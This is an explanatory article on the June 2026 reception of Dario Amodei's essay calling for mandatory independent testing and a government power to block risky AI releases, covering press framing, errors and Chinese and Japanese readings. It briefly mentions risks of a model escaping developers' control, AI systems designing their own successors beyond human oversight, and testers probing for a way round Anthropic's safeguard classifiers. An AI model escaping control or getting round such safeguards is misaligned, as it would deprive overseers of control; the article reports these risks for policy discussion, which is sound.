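# How the press, governments and the AI industry received Dario Amodei's June 2026 call for binding AI regulation

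## What did Amodei ask for in June 2026, and what led up to it?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models. He and other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. On 10 June 2026 he published an essay on his website asking governments, above all the US government, to require independent safety testing of the most powerful AI models and to give themselves the legal power to stop the release of any that fail. Anthropic published two policy documents with the essay, one on AI safety and one on job losses.

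Anthropic had supported AI laws before, but only ones that require developers to publish information and report accidents. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a regulator that could keep a product off the market. The company had filed to sell shares to the public nine days before his call and had released its most capable public model one day before it.

### The safety proposals

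In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes rules for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which are expensive to train and which only a few companies can make. He would identify them with a compute threshold, so the rules would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The Advanced AI Framework that accompanied the essay (Anthropic, 2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and exempts smaller companies.

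A model above the threshold would have to be tested by a body independent of the company that built it. The evaluators would measure four risks: that people use the model to attack computer systems, that they use it to build biological weapons, that the model escapes its developers' control, and that it automates research and development in ways that bring on the other dangers sooner. Amodei leaves open whether the testing is done by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

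If the results are bad enough, the government could "block or deter" deployment. Amodei would confine this power to the four listed risks and wants protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He would also let the government reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. The essay has no passage on open-weight models, although this power would weigh more heavily on developers who publish their weights than on Anthropic, which keeps its own private.

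The remaining duties are less contentious. Developers would have to protect their weights from theft, hire or assign people to try to break into their systems, work with the government against major attackers, and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas. A company that drops a voluntary commitment risks little more than embarrassment, but all of this would be binding regulation, meaning legal duties backed by penalties or by a power to stop a release.

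Amodei's template is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. He argues that AI at its current stage belongs in the same class as cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. The comparison is a little loose, because an airliner design needs the FAA's certificate before it can carry paying passengers, while Amodei's list gives the government power to step in once an assessment has found unacceptable risk. He does not write that every release must wait for approval.

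He also expects the aeroplane comparison to stop applying. The strongest systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and governments may then need more aggressive measures, which he does not specify. His one example of why is biology, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse than anything a hacker could cause. He thinks it would be a mistake to legislate for that stage now.

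### Why disclosure was enough in 2025 and not in 2026

Anthropic had earlier called for governments to pass transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report incidents but do not let the state stop a release. The company backed SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, then SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. When it proposed its own transparency standard in 2025, PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported that Anthropic wanted the rules to stay "lightweight and flexible".

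Amodei stands by all of this. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He thinks a detailed law written then would probably have produced a lot of low-value paperwork and missed the worst risks. He cites Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, he reports, it was very likely that unimportant items would take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest dangers were missing from the list. A statute is much harder to revise than a company policy. For the same reason, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Disclosure was meant to gather evidence that lawmakers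 could later use to write precise rules.

By June 2026, Amodei thought there was now enough evidence of AI's risks. He writes in his essay that "now the risks are clearly here" and that transparency alone is no longer enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company web page with the same title as the essay, makes the same argument.

This works better for some of the four risks than for others. The essay's main example is a model that finds security holes in software, so the cyber risk had taken shape. But Amodei writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own "may not be far behind". By his own reasoning from 2024, a law on those risks might still aim at the wrong thing. He would presumably reply that a government that waits for each danger to appear will always be late. Congress can take several years to act, and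 he thinks even the early steps policymakers were taking ran at least a year behind the technology.

### The other four policy areas, and the money

Safety takes up only the first of the essay's five parts, and critics found plenty to seize on in the rest.

Amodei wants insurance for workers who have to take a pay cut and incentives for employers to keep staff. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for this support.

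He wants regulators to move faster on science. He says the US Food and Drug Administration and its European counterpart should decide now what it would take for them to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments, because he expects AI to flood them with new drug candidates.

To protect civil liberties, Amodei would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. He also argues that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

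In the last part, Amodei calls for a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, and for tighter US export controls on China. He compares a country with powerful AI facing another that is three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

Anthropic attached $350 million to the jobs proposals. On its page about them, it lists $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay for trials and evaluations of promising public policies, and $150 million for a national fellowship programme for people early in their careers. Fortune (2026) reported both sums on 11 June, but ABC News gave the figure as $200 million, and a summary of a VentureBeat story gave the $350 million total. In July the company confirmed the $200 million in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026).

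Neither sum pays for testing AI models. The fellowship will place coaches with nonprofit organisations to help them use AI more effectively, according to *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026). Part of the pledge may therefore also widen the market for Anthropic's products.

### The run-up, April to June 2026

Amodei had been warning about these dangers for some time. In January he published "The Adolescence of Technology", which Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, called a thorough essay on the major risks. According to Amodei, the main change between January and June was one model.

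On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make it generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers obtained a similar model.

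The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of big US banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Reuters also reported the story, citing two sources of its own, in an article that RTÉ published as *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. On 3 June a senator asked Bessent what the Treasury was doing to protect the financial sector from AI-enabled attacks, and named Mythos as the example, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026).

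The best outside evidence of Mythos's abilities comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported an improvement over earlier frontier models, with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the limited release "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos beat other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic would not publish its details. The institute's tests were hacking exercises, so they don't quite settle whether Mythos is better than other models at finding bugs in real software, but they make it hard to dismiss the whole thing as publicity.

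Repairs were also slow. By early June, the software's maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws the project had disclosed to them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a public listing. Fiegerman (2026) reported in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* that the company had just raised that sum at a valuation of $965 billion. The filing matters here because companies that ask for rules have long been suspected of seeking regulatory capture, in which a firm or an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. An established company might welcome expensive safety tests if it can afford them and its smaller rivals can't. A firm about to sell its shares has an obvious interest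 in such rules, but that doesn't prove it wants them for that reason.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI the next day. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives. Most of the order is about defending government computers and critical infrastructure. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury where companies and agencies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

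Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, is the part that bears on Amodei's proposals. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may select those partners together with the government. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. A final clause states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

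Eight days before the essay, the administration had chosen voluntary testing that covered one of Amodei's four risks and gave officials no new power to stop anything. He still thanked the administration for moving "incrementally" towards a larger role for government.

The administration had also moved against state AI laws. The law firm Lathrop GPM reads the June order as building on a December 2025 order about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption matters to AI companies because one weak federal law could override several stronger state laws. Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress first passes a law at least as strong as the company's own framework, and even then it would leave subjects such as child safety to the states.

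On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It was concerned that AI systems might soon design their own successors and that humans might lose control of the process. A commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the report arguably the most important development of that period. Scientific American covered critics' doubts in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

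Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of an industrywide pause. It expected to slow down itself only if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and no system for verifying that existed. Some coverage made the report sound more drastic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public.

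Then, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" the safeguards that a general release would need. A week later, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it called its safeguards robust enough.

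The safeguards are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers had found no universal way round them, though Anthropic acknowledged that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Under the rules Amodei proposed the following day, an independent evaluator would have had to examine a model like this one, and the government could have acted on the findings. No such law was in place when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a government directive.

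## What did American and European newsrooms put first?

Amodei's essay was a news story in its own right for about two days. On 12 June the government's directive on Anthropic's newest models replaced it in the headlines, and by 17 June Axios, in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), was treating the essay as background to the dispute between Anthropic and the government.

In those two days, many newsrooms led with the power to block a model, but the Associated Press (AP) led with jobs, Reuters with state laws and a German technology site with geopolitics. These dozen or so outlets are not a representative sample of the American and European press. Several also printed the same news agency text, so not every headline reflects a separate editorial decision.

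### The power to block a model

Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), opened with the proposal to give the government legal power to "block or deter" dangerous releases. The US news site judged that Anthropic's ideas on regulation and the economy went "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration in Washington". That was fair on 10 June, when President Trump's order had just left testing voluntary, but two days later it no longer reflected what officials were prepared to do. A week later Axios was reporting that the US had both the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model from spreading.

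Bloomberg's story, Fiegerman's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models* (2026), also led with the blocking power, and newspapers elsewhere reprinted it. In the version published by the Miami Herald, *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* (2026), Bloomberg describes the essay as one of Amodei's strongest calls yet for regulation, contrasts it with Trump's "hands-off approach" and does not mention jobs.

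SiliconANGLE, which covers business technology, focused *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026) on the contrast with Trump, who had asked companies to cooperate, whereas Amodei wanted compliance. It called Amodei's proposal far more aggressive than what most people had suggested.

The German news agency dpa sent out a short report before five in the morning on 11 June, under a headline that translates as "Anthropic boss: government should be able to stop risky AI". The weekly Die Zeit published it online automatically as *Anthropic-Chef* (2026), with a notice that its editors had not worked on the text. About an hour later the Swiss site watson ran nearly the same words under Conzett's byline, as *Anthropic-Chef Amodei*. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung, a regional paper in north-west Germany, also ran the report, as *Anthropic-Chef*. Its summary above the text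 added that Amodei was now even demanding a *Notbremse*, an emergency brake, for the government.

The emergency brake is a rather good image for Amodei's proposal, and in one respect it fits better than his own comparison with aircraft certification. A brake stops something already moving, and he wants governments to be able to reverse a release as well as prevent one.

The Spanish agency EFE, writing from Madrid, also led with the proposal to let governments block AI systems. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color ran its report as *El CEO de Anthropic propone que los gobiernos puedan vetar sistemas* (2026). EFE's first sentence included the power to withdraw models already on the market, which many headlines left out.

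VentureBeat, a US technology site, wrote for companies that buy AI. Franzen (2026) added "what enterprises should know" to the headline of *Anthropic CEO calls for FAA-style regulation of powerful AI models*. According to a summary of the story, business leaders should prepare for "FAA-style" holds, in which a regulator might delay or block a model they were counting on. No such law existed, and Congress might never pass one. Customers did lose access to Claude Fable 5 two days later, but not because the model had failed a test under Amodei's scheme.

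### Jobs, and how much room they took

Someone who read only the AP's report could easily have thought that Amodei's essay was about unemployment. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026) began with the $200 million research fund and with Anthropic joining "growing calls" for the industry to cushion people from its own technology. In the version that Fortune published, the power to block a model first appears in the fourteenth of 17 paragraphs.

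WBOC, a local broadcaster in Maryland, published a copy of the story, titled *Anthropic AI Disruptions*, that stops after the thirteenth paragraph. Readers who relied on it learned that the company had made "several suggestions for mitigating safety and security risks", but not what they were.

The AP had reasons for putting Anthropic's fund ahead of the blocking power. Two days earlier OpenAI had promised that the gains from AI would be "widely shared", and on the day of the essay Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to talk about "giving back" to the public. The fund fitted into that continuing story. The company had also committed the money, while the blocking power was only a request to Congress.

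Huamani reported that Anthropic's jobs plan set out what the US government should do if unemployment reached 5%, 10% or an unspecified "unprecedented" level. The latest rate was 4.3%, 0.7 percentage points below the first threshold.

The European broadcaster Euronews drew on the AP and, like the AP, put jobs first. Mealha (2026), in *Anthropic pledges more than €170 million to study AI's impact on jobs*, left safety testing to the last two of fourteen paragraphs. The jobs-first reports on both sides of the Atlantic therefore followed one agency's decision, much as the German-language reports on the blocking power followed dpa's. The agency an editor subscribed to probably mattered more than the editor's country.

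Reuters chose a third lead. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) opened with the company's request that Congress leave state AI rules alone unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law. The essay does not mention preemption; the request comes from the Advanced AI Framework. Trump had been urging Congress to override the states, so for a reporter in Washington this was the part of Anthropic's package that concerned a current dispute.

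The AP was fair to treat jobs and taxes as a major subject. Amodei put safety first, but his section on jobs and taxes is somewhat longer than his section on safety. Bloomberg and dpa left out jobs and taxes entirely, which is as big an omission as the AP's in the opposite direction. Still, the outlets that led with the proposed government power to block releases seem to have had better news judgment. Amodei had been warning about job losses for some time, whereas the call for that power was a real change in what Anthropic wanted from lawmakers.

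The other three parts of the essay received little coverage. A short Axios article mentioned faster drug approval, the ban on domestic use of autonomous weapons and the coalition of democracies, as did the German site The Decoder in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Neither mentioned Amodei's proposal on access to AI for people facing government action.

| Report | Opened with | Jobs proposals | Anthropic's commercial interest |
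|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Power to block releases | A short passage | Predicts accusations of self-interest |
| Miami Herald (Bloomberg text) | Power to block releases | None | Not raised |
| SiliconANGLE | Power to block releases | A line near the top, then the closing paragraphs | Quotes a critical analyst |
| Die Zeit (dpa text) | Power to stop risky AI | None | Mentions earlier criticism, without its content |
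| Huamani (AP text) | $200 million for research on jobs | Most of the story | Mentions the planned share listing |
| Mealha (Euronews) | The same fund | Most of the story | Mentions the planned share listing |
| The Decoder | Binding audits, and AI as a strategic weapon | Detailed summary | Mentions the planned share listing |

### The ABC News interview

ABC News anchor Linsey Davis interviewed Amodei on camera the day the essay came out, and the network published the resulting article that evening as *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (ABC News, 2026). ABC's Philadelphia station carried the article the next day under the same title (Leath, 2026), with a video called "Anthropic CEO raises red flag on AI".

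Amodei described his proposal more modestly than most headline writers did. He told Davis that he wanted the government to be able to block unsafe technology, but "in a narrow way". The proposal was limited to four kinds of risk, which headlines rarely mentioned. He also said that the companies are mainly responsible for making the technology reliable.

Amodei went a little further on taxes than he had in writing, telling ABC News that governments could also raise "the corporate tax in general", which would affect firms that have nothing to do with building AI. He separated this from the help he wanted for a "bumpy but relatively usual transition", such as better unemployment insurance and incentives for companies not to lay people off.

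Davis also asked about a pause in AI development, which Anthropic had discussed the week before in its report on self-improving AI. Amodei clarified that "we should be willing to at least try." He repeated Anthropic's condition that the other developers verifiably stop too, and said this included those in hostile countries.

He then said, "I don't trust China at all." He said that if China had built Mythos, it would have used the model to attack the United States and to help Russia in Ukraine, and might have used it to help Iran and North Korea. He acknowledged that this was a guess by adding "who knows".

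The two answers are compatible, since countries usually insist on verification because they don't trust each other. But they make the pause look remote, because without a working system of verification, Amodei would have to rely on a government he says he doesn't trust.

The interview also made him sound more preoccupied with China than the essay does. In the essay, he names China once, in a sentence about chip export controls, and otherwise writes about "adversaries" and autocracies.

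### A Cold War playbook?

The Decoder focused entirely on that side of the essay. It argued that Amodei no longer treats AI as a consumer technology and now puts it in the same category as nuclear weapons. In its account, he imagines armies of autonomous drones and wants democracies to share their supply chains with one another while cutting off everyone else. The Decoder called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

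Much in the essay supports the Cold War reading, although Amodei does not use the phrase "Cold War". Members of his coalition would defend one another and share intelligence gathered with AI. If some regimes stay outside it, he wants democracies to be able to "contain and outcompete" them, and containment was the name of American policy towards the Soviet Union.

The Decoder's description of democracies "walling themselves off" is less accurate, because it leaves out Amodei's proposal to admit countries that are not natural allies if they meet the coalition's standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, and he insists that members keep full authority over their own affairs. A sceptic could reply that outsiders have little choice when the coalition sets the terms and controls the chips, and Amodei does want to make staying out "less and less attractive".

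The reading also fits the end of the essay much better than the beginning. Amodei bases the safety rules on a comparison with aircraft and makes the nuclear comparison only later. Someone who read The Decoder's headline first might have expected a defence strategy, but the essay's first item is closer to product safety law. To its credit, the site then explained that item in more detail than the general news reports did.

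### A company that asks to be regulated

Several newsrooms were as interested in who was calling for regulation as in the proposals, because companies rarely ask the state to restrain them. Fortune ran the boldest headline, "Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys". That was generous to Anthropic, since taxes on AI companies are only one of Amodei's two suggestions for financing income support. The other, a higher capital gains tax, would fall on investors of every kind. Huamani reported both options accurately further down in the article.

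The less flattering explanation for Amodei's call is that the rules would benefit Anthropic. Axios predicted on the first day that the proposals would bring "a new set of accusations" that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, but it quoted nobody making the charge. The same day, SiliconANGLE published such an accusation from Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who saw a market leader trying to freeze the market.

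Other outlets reported facts that could support this suspicion but did not raise it themselves. The AP, Euronews and The Decoder all mentioned that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, without connecting this to the rules it wanted. The version of Bloomberg's story that ran in the Miami Herald does not mention the listing, although Fiegerman had reported the filing nine days earlier. The news agency dpa reported that parts of the AI industry and the White House had already criticised Anthropic for favouring regulation, but did not explain their objections.

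The Decoder reported that the framework would apply only to developers that train models above the compute threshold and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Exempting smaller companies makes it less obvious that the rules would hurt them, though the exemption may not be wide enough. Axios and SiliconANGLE left it out when they raised the question of dominance. The Decoder didn't discuss dominance, so none of the three reports gave readers both sides of the argument.

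Axios also predicted that Anthropic would be accused of using "frightening future scenarios as a marketing ploy". The Financial Times later analysed official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic or Amodei from 2026, and found that five words in every 1,000 related to risk, regulation or restrictions. The figure for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was 0.6. The analysis appeared on 22 June in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

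The gap is large, but a word count is not enough to establish a motive. A company that believed its products were dangerous would write in much the same way as one that had found that warnings help sales. And by the time the figures came out, critics thought Anthropic's warnings had helped to trigger the US ban on foreign access to its newest models, a ban that had just lost the company customers.

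### What the reports got wrong

SiliconANGLE made the most consequential mistake about the essay itself when it reported that Amodei wants independent auditors to have "effective veto power". He would give that power to the government, which would decide "in light of" what the evaluators found. A veto would make the auditors private regulators. Amodei's call for protection against political favouritism makes sense only because he expects public officials to make the decision.

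SiliconANGLE also claimed that the essay never uses the word "voluntary". Amodei uses it twice in one footnote, where he discusses Anthropic's own safety policies. The error is minor, but it shows the writer trying too hard to draw a clean contrast with Trump's order.

The dpa report contains a subtler error. It says the private evaluators would be *von der Regierung beauftragt* (commissioned by the government), whereas Amodei writes that the government would authorise and inspect them. Under the framework, developers would hire the evaluators, as The Decoder correctly reported, and an evaluator who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Readers of Die Zeit would not have learned about this conflict of interest, which Anthropic proposes to address with a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

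ABC News called the essay a "letter" in one paragraph and an essay in the next. More misleadingly, it said Mythos "was never widely released to the public" without mentioning that Anthropic had put a model of the same class on general sale the day before. The omission is odd in an article about whether such models need testing before release.

The AP's Huamani misdescribed Trump's order, writing that it set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release. The month actually comes before a release to other trusted partners, and developers can decline, as Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* made clear. SiliconANGLE made the same mistake about the timing but said that the scheme was voluntary. The AP left that out, so its readers could reasonably have concluded that the government was already doing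 most of what Amodei was asking for.

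## How was the essay read in Japan, China and other countries?

On 15 June Cloud Watch, a Japanese trade site for business computing, devoted its weekly column on foreign technology to the essay. The column's headline, *AIを作った者が自らへの縛りを求める Anthropic CEOの異端の提言* (2026), translates roughly as "The maker of AI asks for restraints on himself: a heterodox proposal from Anthropic's CEO".

The headline's word for "heterodox" is 異端 (*itan*), the ordinary Japanese term for religious heresy and the opposite of orthodoxy. In business writing it is milder and can even be a compliment, since an *itanji* is a maverick. In both senses the word describes someone who belongs to the group he disagrees with, so the headline presents Amodei as a dissenter inside the AI industry. He would probably agree that he is an insider but not that he is still a dissenter, since he writes in the essay that he is encouraged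 to see Anthropic's peers "come around" to positions it had held for years.

The subtitle adds that he proposes "FAA-style safety regulation". Like many Western newsrooms, then, Cloud Watch put the safety rules first.

Two days later the Daiwa Institute of Research, part of a large Tokyo brokerage group, published eight pages on the US order of 12 June that had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Nitta and Tanabe (2026), in *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか* ("Why did the US government halt the most advanced AI?"), do not mention the essay and worry instead about supply. Big Japanese banks that had been arranging access to Mythos Preview and testing it now had to rethink the work they were building around it. The two analysts advise companies to use several vendors, prepare a substitute for each model, and add "loss of access for political reasons" to their emergency plans.

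Even so, Nitta and Tanabe come close to Amodei's subject when they say they think export controls on a model could bring the government near to screening releases in advance. They sketch three possible futures. In the first, which they consider most likely, the order remains a one-off. In the second, all the strongest models need safety evaluations and talks with the government before release. In the third, the US writes a full set of rules for rating models and deciding who may use them. They write that such rules would make it harder for officials to single out one company but would cost developers more. Amodei proposed a similar trade-off to Washington, though his rules would test the model rather than check the user's nationality.

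### First reports in China

Before dawn on 11 June, Beijing time, the financial news site Wallstreetcn published Yang's *Anthropic CEO：政府应有权阻止、限制高风险新AI模型的部署* ("Anthropic CEO: government should have the power to block or restrict high-risk new AI models"). Like Bloomberg, Yang led with the blocking power and the contrast with Trump's voluntary scheme, and left out jobs. The story also did not mention chips or China.

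Yang also observed that by choosing who could use Mythos, Anthropic was already doing something like a regulator's work while it asked for a real regulator. Yang doubted that anything would come of the request, because Washington preferred light rules. The government intervened two days later, but not in the way Amodei had proposed.

The AI news site Xinzhiyuan was much more excited. In its article, which Sina reposted on 23 June as Sina Tech's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), it said that the essay deserved a place in the history of AI and that the age of self-regulation was over. It wanted large models placed under a *jinguzhou*, the "tightening spell" that a monk in the novel *Journey to the West* uses to control the Monkey King by squeezing the band around his head.

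Xinzhiyuan correctly reported that the government, not the private auditors, would hold the veto, a point SiliconANGLE had got wrong. But it misreported who the law would cover. It said the rules would apply to anyone who passed the compute threshold, had $500 million in AI revenue or spent $1 billion on AI research. In fact, a company would have to pass the compute threshold and also meet one of the two financial tests. Xinzhiyuan's version would cover a small laboratory that trained one very large model, which is the sort of company the exemption protects.

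The article covers only testing, jobs and drug approval. One subheading reads "science and rights", but the text beneath it does not discuss rights. The article does not mention surveillance, autonomous weapons, the coalition of democracies or Amodei's support for controls to deny China advanced chips. These are awkward subjects for a Chinese site, but most American and European newsrooms skipped the same passages without any such reason, so the omission alone is not evidence of caution.

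### A Fudan reading: the commercial motive

Yao Xu and Guo Borui were much more suspicious in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, written for Fudan University in Shanghai and released on 15 June 2026. They covered all five parts of the essay and read it as policy advocacy, market competition and political communication at once. In their view, safety and profit "can reinforce each other".

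Yao and Guo's first commercial argument is that the essay helps Anthropic with its planned share sale, because a company preparing to go public has to persuade investors that it can manage its risks. They cite the passages on the state laws Anthropic supported, its pledge to absorb increases in electricity prices caused by data centres, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Together, they argue, such passages may turn a reputation for safety into an asset that investors can put a price on.

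All three passages are in the essay, but they would be odd material for a prospectus. Amodei lists the state laws as part of an argument that such laws are no longer enough. The electricity pledge is half a sentence in a paragraph about economic anxiety. In the third passage, Amodei warns that companies can become powerful enough to capture the state, and he wants more checks on them than private firms usually have. Yao and Guo read this as the opposite, a request for AI companies to have more room to take part in governance.

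The essay never mentions a share sale, but we can infer little from that because American securities law discourages companies from promoting their shares before a listing. The essay does include measures that would worry investors, such as taxes on AI companies and government power to take the firm's main product off the market.

A companion piece, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), makes the argument better. Published on 17 June, it discusses Anthropic's report on self-improving AI rather than Amodei's essay. It points out that the figures the company uses to show that danger is near also show investors how capable its models are. Amodei's claim that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models now have strategic importance for whole nations likewise advertises the model's capabilities.

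Unlike some other Chinese writers, the business outlet Rongzhong Finance rejected the idea that the warnings were sales talk. In a 16 June article on TMTPost, *讽刺：Anthropic求监管，第一个被监管“反噬”* ("Irony: Anthropic sought regulation and was the first to suffer from it"), it argued that marketing no longer explains a company's warnings once its rivals and the field's most respected scientists are giving the same ones. It named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

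Hinton and Bengio are useful to cite because neither has a frontier model to sell. But they support only Amodei's view of the danger, and a company can be right about a danger while still preferring a remedy that suits its own interests.

Yao and Guo's other commercial argument is about barriers to entry, and it goes in three steps:

- Anthropic already pays for adversarial testing and compliance reviews under its Responsible Scaling Policy.
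- A law requiring everyone to do the same would therefore cost Anthropic little extra.
- It would cost start-ups, universities and the open-source community a lot, and Anthropic would face less competition.

In TMTPost's *Anthropic 万字 AI 治理长文* (2026), a commentator reached the same conclusion from Amodei's own comparison with aircraft. The commentator argued that aviation is an oligopoly because compliance is extremely expensive, and that an FAA for AI would create the same barrier to entry.

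This is mostly wrong for the groups Yao and Guo name. Few universities or young companies could afford to train a model above the compute threshold, and the framework exempts smaller developers anyway. Yao and Guo may have missed the exemption because it is not in the essay, which is their only listed source besides Anthropic's statement on the June order.

The aircraft argument is also weaker than it looks. Designing an airliner costs billions before any regulator approves it, so there would be few manufacturers even without certificates, and the same is true of frontier models. The worry is reasonable for mid-sized developers, which are large enough for the law to cover but not rich enough to absorb the cost easily. Those that publish their weights would be worst off because they cannot recall a model.

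### A Fudan reading: the political motive

In the more original second half of their analysis, Yao and Guo argue that Amodei was trying to repair Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration by bringing the company's idea of safety closer to American national strategy.

Their first piece of evidence is Amodei's proposal to ban the *domestic* use of fully autonomous weapons. The dangers of such weapons cross borders, they write, so a framework that was truly about human safety would ban their use everywhere. In their view, limiting the ban to the United States makes safety a matter of homeland security, which suits an "America First" government.

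Amodei does set a domestic limit, and he defends it. He sees a legitimate case for using these weapons against foreign adversaries, giving Russia's invasion of Ukraine as his example, and no justification for using them against Americans. But Yao and Guo leave out the proposal just before it, that all fully autonomous weapons be subject to courts, legislation and senior human officers, perhaps with a judge or a legal panel holding an "off switch". He does not confine that rule to domestic use. Their criticism still holds in a weaker form, because the courts and officers would belong to the country that owned the weapons, so the rule would give foreign civilians little protection.

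The proposal makes little sense as a peace offering to the administration. In their chronology, Nitta and Tanabe trace the quarrel to February, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to reconsider its bans on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Four months later, Amodei asked Congress to write versions of both limits into law.

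One detail supports Yao and Guo. Anthropic's own rule against autonomous weapons had no geographic limit, according to Fudan University's companion piece, while the essay accepts such weapons abroad. The difference could be a concession to the Pentagon, or Anthropic could simply be refusing to sell something it doesn't think the law should forbid.

Yao and Guo also cite the coalition of democracies as evidence. They argue that by tying technical standards to shared values and calling for tighter chip controls, Amodei makes Anthropic part of the US strategy of competing with China, in the hope of easier treatment at home.

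Amodei takes the American side, but two of his points suggest that he wasn't only trying to please the White House. He opens that part of the essay by rejecting the idea that the goal is to "diffuse our technology stack around the world", though spreading American AI abroad was the administration's own export policy. He also asks Congress to tighten the chip controls. Yao and Guo describe the coalition as a group of ideologically aligned democracies. Amodei would start with those countries, but he also makes an offer to less aligned ones, which Yao and Guo, like The Decoder, leave out.

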